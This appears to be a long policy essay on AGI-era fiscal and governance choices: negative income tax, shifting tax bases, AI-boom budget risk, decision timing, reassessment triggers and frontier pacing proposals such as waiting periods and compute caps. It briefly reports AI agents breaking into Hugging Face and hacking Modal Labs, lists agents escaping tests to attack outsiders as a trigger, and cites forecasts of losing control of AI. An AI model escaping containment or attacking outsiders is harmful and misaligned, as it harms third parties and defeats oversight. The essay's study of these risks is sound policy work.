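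Employment statistics also arrive late. The ADP data end in June 2026, and hiring that month reflected budgets that managers had set earlier, often with older models in mind. The data therefore cannot show the effect of later AI agents, such as the one that set a record on the Remote Labor Index in November.

Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects the impact to show up in wages before employment, so job counts may not be the right place to look first. In the American data so far, however, the gap for young workers has appeared in employment and not in base pay. But Imas is describing a later stage, in which AI agents have become good at working together as well as at individual skills, and most benchmarks do not yet track how well agents work together. A ministry should collect data on both wages and employment, including the starting pay of new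 hires, because an average over all staff would hide changes in starting pay.

### The case for a negative income tax

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven policies, looking for ones that would work whether AI displaces few workers or nearly all of them. They consider how each policy would affect people's agency and democratic power, how it would affect welfare and resilience, whether it would last across different scenarios, and how feasible it is. These criteria can conflict. For example, a generous payment that a government could cancel at any time would do well on welfare but leave people with little power.

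A companion paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures in labour policy, welfare and taxation against futures that range from mild disruption to a theoretical limit at which the economy no longer needs human labour. The assessment was an "automated, multi-agent evaluation", in which AI agents did the work that a panel of economists would usually do. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, meaning one that a government would have little reason to regret in any of these futures. The strategy centres on a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

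Under a negative income tax, the government tops up low incomes and withdraws the payment gradually as earnings rise:

payment = *G* − *t* × earnings

Here *G* is the amount paid to someone with no earnings and *t* is the withdrawal rate. Suppose *G* is €10,000 a year and *t* is 50%. Someone who earns €12,000 gets €4,000, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of €20,000. If a €30,000 job disappears, the person who held it becomes entitled to €10,000 a year, and nobody has to prove that AI was the cause. If 500,000 people lose such jobs, the cost rises by €5 billion a year without a new law, but that extra cost never arises if AI displaces nobody. This is a good reason to prefer such a payment to a programme whose size the government has to guess in advance.

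A universal basic income can have the same effect. If everyone received €10,000 and paid an extra 50% tax on their first €20,000 of earnings, each person would end up with as much as under the negative income tax. But the gross budget would look far larger, which matters in a parliament.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives priority to expanding unemployment insurance if job losses fall short of unprecedented unemployment, with extra help for affected sectors and for basic needs. It also proposes encouraging companies to manage displacement gradually. Under its proposals, governments might need a basic income, public wealth funds or a way of sharing company ownership only if AI replaced a large share of the workforce, and Anthropic is less certain about these measures.

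Most rich countries already have unemployment insurance, so their governments could expand it quickly. But it usually pays people who have lost a job and have a record of contributions, whereas a negative income tax would also cover young people who have not been hired, the group most affected so far.

### Objections to the plan

Econlib's *Negative Income Tax* gives the traditional objection that such a tax discourages work in two ways. A guaranteed income lets people meet their basic needs with less work, and because the payment shrinks as they earn more, each hour of work adds less to their income. With a 50% withdrawal rate and a 10% payroll tax, a worker keeps only 40 cents of each extra euro. Lowering the withdrawal rate to 25% would let the worker keep 65 cents, but people earning up to €40,000 would then receive payments, and the programme would cost far more. The objection is strongest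 while jobs are plentiful. If AI could do most work more cheaply than people, the economy would lose little if the programme led some people to work less.

Timing is also a practical problem. Tax offices often work with annual income, but someone who loses a job in March needs money in April. A government would need monthly earnings data before the payment could respond to a sudden shock. It could build a system to collect that data now, and the system would be useful for ordinary benefits even if AI displaced nobody.

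The automated scoring deserves caution too. Agents can apply the same criteria to 24 measures in many futures, which a panel of people would find hard. But nobody has seen an economy without human labour, so nobody can check the scores against results. Agents that learned from the same economic literature may also repeat its errors, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence. A finance ministry could repeat the exercise with other companies' models and different weights on the criteria. If the negative income tax no longer ranked first, the original ranking would have depended on choices that ministers should make themselves.

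Google has an interest in public acceptance of AI, and a payment funded by general taxation would suit it better than one funded by a levy on AI companies. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay by Jacobs and Imas, says its essays are meant to start conversations and are not Google's official view. The economist Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax decades before AGI was a policy question, so the idea does not depend on Google's motives, though it leaves open who should pay for it.

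### When income moves from wages to profits

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. Suppose, for illustration, that a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and that 5% of national income moves from wages to profits. The government loses 1.5% of national income in wage tax (30% of 5%) and gains 1% in profit tax (20% of 5%), so revenue falls by 0.5% of national income.

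Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and AI shifts 5% of national income from wages to profits. If wages were at first 60% of national income and profits 40%, total revenue would fall from 26% of national income to 25.5%. Growth of about 2% would make up the difference in money terms, so a country where AI raised output quickly could collect more tax than before, though it would probably also spend more on people without work. If the shifted profits went to a foreign AI company that the country could not tax, it would lose the full 1.5% of national income it had collected on those wages. This is a particular risk for European governments that depend on American models.

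Trammell and Ho point out that the share of income going to owners of capital could rise greatly after AGI even if many well-paid jobs remain. Payments under a negative income tax would then rise only slightly, because few people's earnings would have fallen below the limit for receiving them.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose changing the tax base as labour's share of income falls. They would tax most consumption at a uniform rate, because people who live on profits also spend money. They would also tax economic rents, which are returns above the minimum an investor needs to invest. If a company would build a data centre for an 8% return but earns 20% because it has few competitors, a tax on the extra 12 points would not stop it from building, though a tax on the first 8 points might.

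This is a sound principle, but an official would struggle to apply it. The return an investor needed depends on the risk when the investment was made, and the return on a risky investment that succeeds looks like a rent afterwards. The consumption tax also takes a larger share of income from poor households, because they save less. At a 20% rate, someone who spent all of a €10,000 payment would pay about €1,700 of it in tax. The two proposals can work together only if the government allows for this tax when it sets the payment.

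*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale. Revenue would grow with the use of AI, and a government could collect it on sales by foreign suppliers whose profits it cannot tax. But a hospital that used AI to treat more patients would pay on the same basis as a company that used it to replace its staff. A company that ran its own model might not buy anything taxable. A country with few AI companies of its own has more reason to consider such a tax than one that can tax AI companies' profits directly.

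### Budgets that depend on an AI boom

A finance ministry can also make the opposite mistake and treat future growth from AI as money it already has. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates the effect of faster growth on the US federal budget. In its mildest scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point in most of the private sector, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, the economy is about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, and federal debt is 136% of GDP instead of the officially projected 175%. That is still well above the 2026 level of 101%.

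Even this improvement is uncertain. Of the 39 points, only two come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another seven come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt. The other 30 appear because, under current law and the official projection methods, public spending grows more slowly than the economy. Past governments have usually let much of that spending keep pace, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be partly illusory.

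Their three other scenarios are less favourable. In the most severe, productivity grows a percentage point faster, but the number of workers falls by 6% and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they especially value policies that work well in several of them. They acknowledge that AI might have little economic effect, but do not analyse that possibility. It would be the worst outcome for a government that had already cut taxes in expectation of a boom.

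In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in global finance, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes problems in one area more likely to spread. It also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and dependent on AI producing the expected profits.

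Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's sales rise, which helps its share price. A cloud company may also sell bonds to build data centres that the same AI company has promised to rent. If the AI company's customers then pay less than it expected, all three companies lose money, and so do the bondholders.

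AGI would not necessarily prevent this. Several companies could develop equally capable systems and compete on price until most of the benefit went to customers. More efficient models could also leave expensive data centres underused. Even a finance minister who is confident that AGI will arrive by 2030 cannot be sure that AI companies will earn the profits their lenders and shareholders expect.

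Suppose a government expects an extra €4 billion a year in tax from AI companies and their shareholders, and uses it to pay for a permanent cut in payroll tax. If only half the money arrives, it has to borrow €2 billion a year, or €20 billion over a decade before interest. It could instead put the first few years' receipts into a reserve or use them to repay debt, and cut payroll tax once the revenue had proved reliable. It should also test its budget against a scenario in which AI shares crash but AI keeps improving, because it could then lose tax on both profits and wages while more people qualify for support.

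## Deciding when to act

A finance ministry loses little by holding AI revenue in reserve until it proves reliable. But a government that delays hiring people to test AI, or helping companies protect their models from theft, could run out of time. Governments have to decide when to start each measure without knowing when AGI will arrive.

The simplest rule is the earlier inequality, *p* × *L* > *C*, which compares the expected loss from being unprepared with the cost of preparing. If the cost of preparing is 1 and the loss from being unprepared is 20, preparing is worthwhile once the probability of needing it exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

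But the rule compares preparing now with never preparing, while most officials are choosing between this year and next. Suppose preparation takes five years. A ministry that starts now finishes at the end of 2031, and one that starts a year later finishes at the end of 2032, so the delay matters only if AGI arrives in 2032. LEAP's median expert gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or roughly 1.5% a year if spread evenly. The expected loss from a year's delay is therefore 0.015 × 20, or 0.3. Waiting makes sense only if there is more than a 30% chance that the ministry will learn during the year that it can save the whole cost of preparation, which is 1. If the chance of arrival in 2032 were 10%, the expected loss would be 2, which is more than preparation costs, so nothing the ministry might learn could justify the delay.

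### Where the rule breaks down

The probability at which acting breaks even depends on the cost of being unprepared, which nobody has observed. If preparing costs 1, that probability is 20% when being unprepared costs 5, and 0.5% when it costs 200. An official who wants a measure can therefore justify it by assuming a larger disaster. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can support almost any level of spending on precautions. They add that the costs of acting too early are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and slow to appear. For example, statistics don't include start-ups that never formed because they could not afford to comply with a rule.

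It helps to start with a programme's cost and work out how large a loss it would have to prevent. If a programme costs €500 million and the chance of needing it is 10%, it has to prevent a loss of at least €5 billion to justify its cost. Ministers can then debate whether a loss that large is plausible, which is easier than estimating the loss from scratch.

The rule also does not account for whether a government can reverse a measure. Suppose a measure costs 1 a year. If the government can cancel it after the first year, it risks 1, and a 5% probability is enough. If the measure is locked in for ten years, the government risks 10, and the break-even probability rises to 50%. An expiry date can turn the second kind of measure into the first. But waiting can also be irreversible, because no later law will recover a model's weights once someone has stolen them.

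Some measures create new dangers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal in which the United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence until 2040 under "mutually assured compute destruction". The name suggests that each side could destroy the other's AI chips, as nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities. This might deter cheating, but a false alarm could also trigger an attack. If a measure that costs 1 has a 5% chance of causing damage of 20, its expected cost doubles to 2, and the break-even probability doubles to 10%.

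### Sorting measures by how much they depend on timelines

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful no matter when AGI arrives from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. The second group needs to be divided further, because a government can prepare a measure without putting it into force.

| When to act | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now, whatever the forecast | Staff who can test frontier models; incident reporting and reviews; protection for whistleblowers; security for models and public networks | Present AI already makes them useful |
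| Prepare now, then hold | Draft rules for compulsory testing; crisis plans; a system that could pay many newly unemployed people quickly; tools for slowing AI development | They take years to build but cost little until used |
| Only on strong evidence | A long halt to frontier training; closing a profession's training courses; permanent tax cuts paid for by expected AI profits | Mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse |

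*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, has good examples of the first two groups. It recommends that the government fund its Center for AI Standards and Innovation properly and hold regular exercises with companies. It also recommends that officials plan compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. CNAS considers a wait-and-see approach inadequate for many AI risks because defences take time to develop. It adds that a disaster could set back AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

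The right group also depends on the subject. Sarma and colleagues would have security agencies respond to demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter plausible timelines, while research funding continues regardless and labour policy responds to observed effects on jobs. They acknowledge, however, that retraining capacity and new benefit systems take years to set up. A labour ministry therefore has to start building these systems before it has evidence of job losses, even if it waits for that evidence before paying out money.

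### Triggers for reassessment

A measure that has been put on hold needs a trigger, an observation that would lead the government to reconsider it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume AGI is distant. The other two triggers in this table would suit a labour ministry and a security agency.

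| Trigger | Who sees it first | How late a government would know |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes multiweek software projects | The developer, then evaluators such as METR | Months, unless evaluators test unreleased models |
| AI automates over half of AI research | The developer | Possibly never, without access to its records |
| Employment falls across many exposed occupations | Payroll firms and statistical offices | Months after employers change their hiring plans |
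| AI agents break out of a test and attack outsiders | The developer or the victims | Days, if the law requires a report |

The software trigger may already have been met. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and METR put the best agent's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more in April 2026. If the horizon doubled every three months from 16 hours, it passed 80 hours in November. If it doubles every seven months, it will pass that mark in August 2027. Checking this by timing four people on each of 50 two-week tasks would take 16,000 hours of skilled work, or about eight years of one person's time. The trigger also needs a stated success rate.

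The research trigger has a worse problem, because "half of AI research" can mean several things. AI models write 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so by that measure the company passed the threshold some time ago. But METR found that AI still needed people for the most important parts of training. A government should choose one definition, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, and ask companies for that figure every month. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

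They also advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. Capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and AI has passed many that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. That history equally supports having automatic triggers, since a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A sensible compromise is for a trigger to require a decision without dictating what it should be. Ministers would have 30 days to say publicly which of the measures held in reserve they will use, and to give reasons if they use none.

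### The call for tools to slow AI down

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. It is the hardest current decision about when to act, because pacing could be costly, rivals abroad may not join in, and AI companies hold most of the evidence.

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so in the sorting above their request belongs with measures to prepare and hold.

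Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that, according to the signatories, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each gains by speeding up, regardless of what the other does, so both end up racing fast. A binding agreement can solve this only if each company can check that the other is complying.

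The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI paused its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Sam Altman said that AI development might need pacing so that society could prepare for new capabilities. By then the US government had held up individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But holding back a release does not stop a company from using the model for its own research.

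### Amodei's proposal and the effect of a waiting period

That internal use is the target of one of the five principles for legislation in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. The other four are:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally;
- compulsory outside testing, with a power to block releases and training;
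- independent evaluators who work inside the companies;
- capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

The fifth is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve the next one. Amodei suggests it might last 60 to 90 days. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

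During the wait, researchers could carry on with the older model. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of research at the speed that the older model allows. The time to finish it then depends on the length of the wait and on how much the new model helps:

| Wait | If the new model doubles research speed | If it makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
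| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

With a 60-day wait, for example, researchers do the first 60 days' work of a 180-day project at the old speed. If the new model doubles research speed, the remaining work takes 60 days, and the wait makes development take a third longer. If the model brings a tenfold gain, the wait makes development take four times as long. A waiting period therefore slows development only a little if AI turns out not to help much and slows it a lot if it does, which is useful when nobody knows which will happen. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed that developers pause certain work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Their scheme would cause no delay when models pass, but it depends on the tests finding the danger.

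A company could weaken the waiting period by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Legislators would need to measure each new model against the best one that had already completed its wait.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents as a sign of commercial pressure. In the table, 14 days adds about 8% to the development time if the new model doubles research speed, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait later. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. OpenAI's leaders have instead argued for shared limits on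 capability, and its chief scientist would base some of them on pretraining loss.

### Limiting the compute that goes into research

Another proposal would leave companies free to use any model but limit how much of their computing power goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it could work:

1. **Log.** The company records every job its chips run, with the owner, the time, the type of chip and the code or data involved.
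2. **Classify.** AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
3. **Disclose.** Every two weeks, the company publishes how it divided its compute, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something else.
4. **Audit.** A third party checks the records.

In their examples, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and work for customers takes 51%. If research depended equally on compute and labour, as in the earlier calculation, this cut would slow it to a little over half its former pace. The effect would fade as the company bought more chips. Once total compute had grown 3.3-fold, a 20% share would give research as much compute as it had before the cut.

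Deciding what counts as capabilities research will cause the most disputes. A better method for spotting a model's mistakes, for example, makes the model both safer and more useful, and Dean and Larsen admit that there are many such cases. Counting all of them as capabilities research makes cheating harder, but it also limits some of the safety work that the extra time was meant to allow.

The random sample would work well if auditors could recognise a disguised project. If a company had mislabelled 5% of its supposedly harmless computing, a sample of 30 projects, chosen in proportion to their compute, would include at least one mislabelled project 79% of the time. If it had mislabelled 1%, the sample for a single report would include one only 26% of the time, but a year of samples almost certainly would. Sampling cannot find work that the company never logged, such as research on another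 firm's chips. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, and estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

SB 27, introduced in the California legislature on December 7, 2026, would use both methods. The bill, one of several covered in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), would cap the share of compute for frontier research and impose a waiting period from April 2027, but it leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill but writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now accepts that risk because he expects AI to improve itself soon. This reasoning matches the break-even rule, under which a higher probability of harm justifies a costlier measure, but his change of mind is justified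 only if his forecast is sound.

### The case against pacing

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies are shaping rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he again argues that compliance costs favour large laboratories, and adds that companies making many small, specialised models could not afford them. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that he has also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. People who want more regulation share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

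Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. A waiting period also hurts the leader at least as much as its followers, who can use the time to catch up. The charge of regulatory capture applies more to audits and licences than to the waiting period. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down alone, without permission, but its choice of 14 days over 60 suggests that it is willing to slow down only a little.

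Sacks's point about small models is harder to answer, because exempting them weakens the rules. SB 27 applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect companies to avoid the wait by doing research with new models below that threshold. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they would remove or revise the exemption. To avoid burdening start-ups, a legislature could exempt models made by small companies and cover every model, whatever its size, that a large developer uses for its own AI research. A large developer could then, however, hand some of its research to a start-up.

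The most serious objection to slowing down for long is that China could catch up. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait made each model 30 days late when AI doubled research speed. With three models a year, those delays would add up to 90 days a year, and the lead could disappear in two to four years if Chinese developers kept their pace. It would disappear sooner if AI sped up research even more.

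Amodei proposes combining pacing with export controls on chips and talks with China. He notes that the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though that is far from a shared limit. A lead is also of little use if a rival can steal the model, so a few weeks spent protecting it could preserve more of the lead than they use up. None of this would justify the United States slowing down alone for years, but it can accept a short waiting period while it finds out whether China will agree to one.

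Delay also harms the people who would benefit from faster research, and they are as real as those who might suffer from an accident. To use invented numbers, if AI would help find a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, getting it three months later would mean 25,000 more deaths. The waiting period doesn't affect existing models, and under SB 27 companies could sell a new model to customers while they waited to use it for AI research. The loss would be much greater under a long halt to all frontier training.

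Weak verification is the best practical reason to delay action. A rule that only honest companies obey lets dishonest ones get ahead. SB 27 would not require independent checks of compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after its cap takes effect, and the regulator could not audit the reports itself before then. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that a slowdown would need the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. No such verification system exists across companies, let alone between countries. A government should therefore build the audits before it imposes a strict cap, but a short waiting period, which has smaller drawbacks, could reasonably start sooner.

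### The critics who want more

Other critics think these proposals would do far too little. More than 50,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence by November 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. *AI 2040* calls for the international deal, public AI research and a delay of more than a decade. It predicts that people will lose effective control of AI if the present race continues, and on that view a delay of 60 days per model would only postpone the loss.

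A moratorium would make the prisoner's dilemma worse, because the longer everyone else stops, the more anyone who cheats gains. A government would also need strong evidence to justify one, and evidence strong enough to persuade everyone may come too late. The more modest measures can at least give governments time to look for it. Lifland and colleagues hope that SB 27 could gain about a year, which they call quite optimistic, but they worry that it offers "too little slowdown, too late". One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by May 2027, a month after the bill's limits would begin.

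Even an official who does not accept that date can see that record-keeping has to start before a cap does. Auditors cannot tell whether a company has cut its research computing unless they know how much it used before. Companies could begin recording their use now without slowing any research. If they start only when a cap takes effect, auditors will have no earlier figures for comparison.
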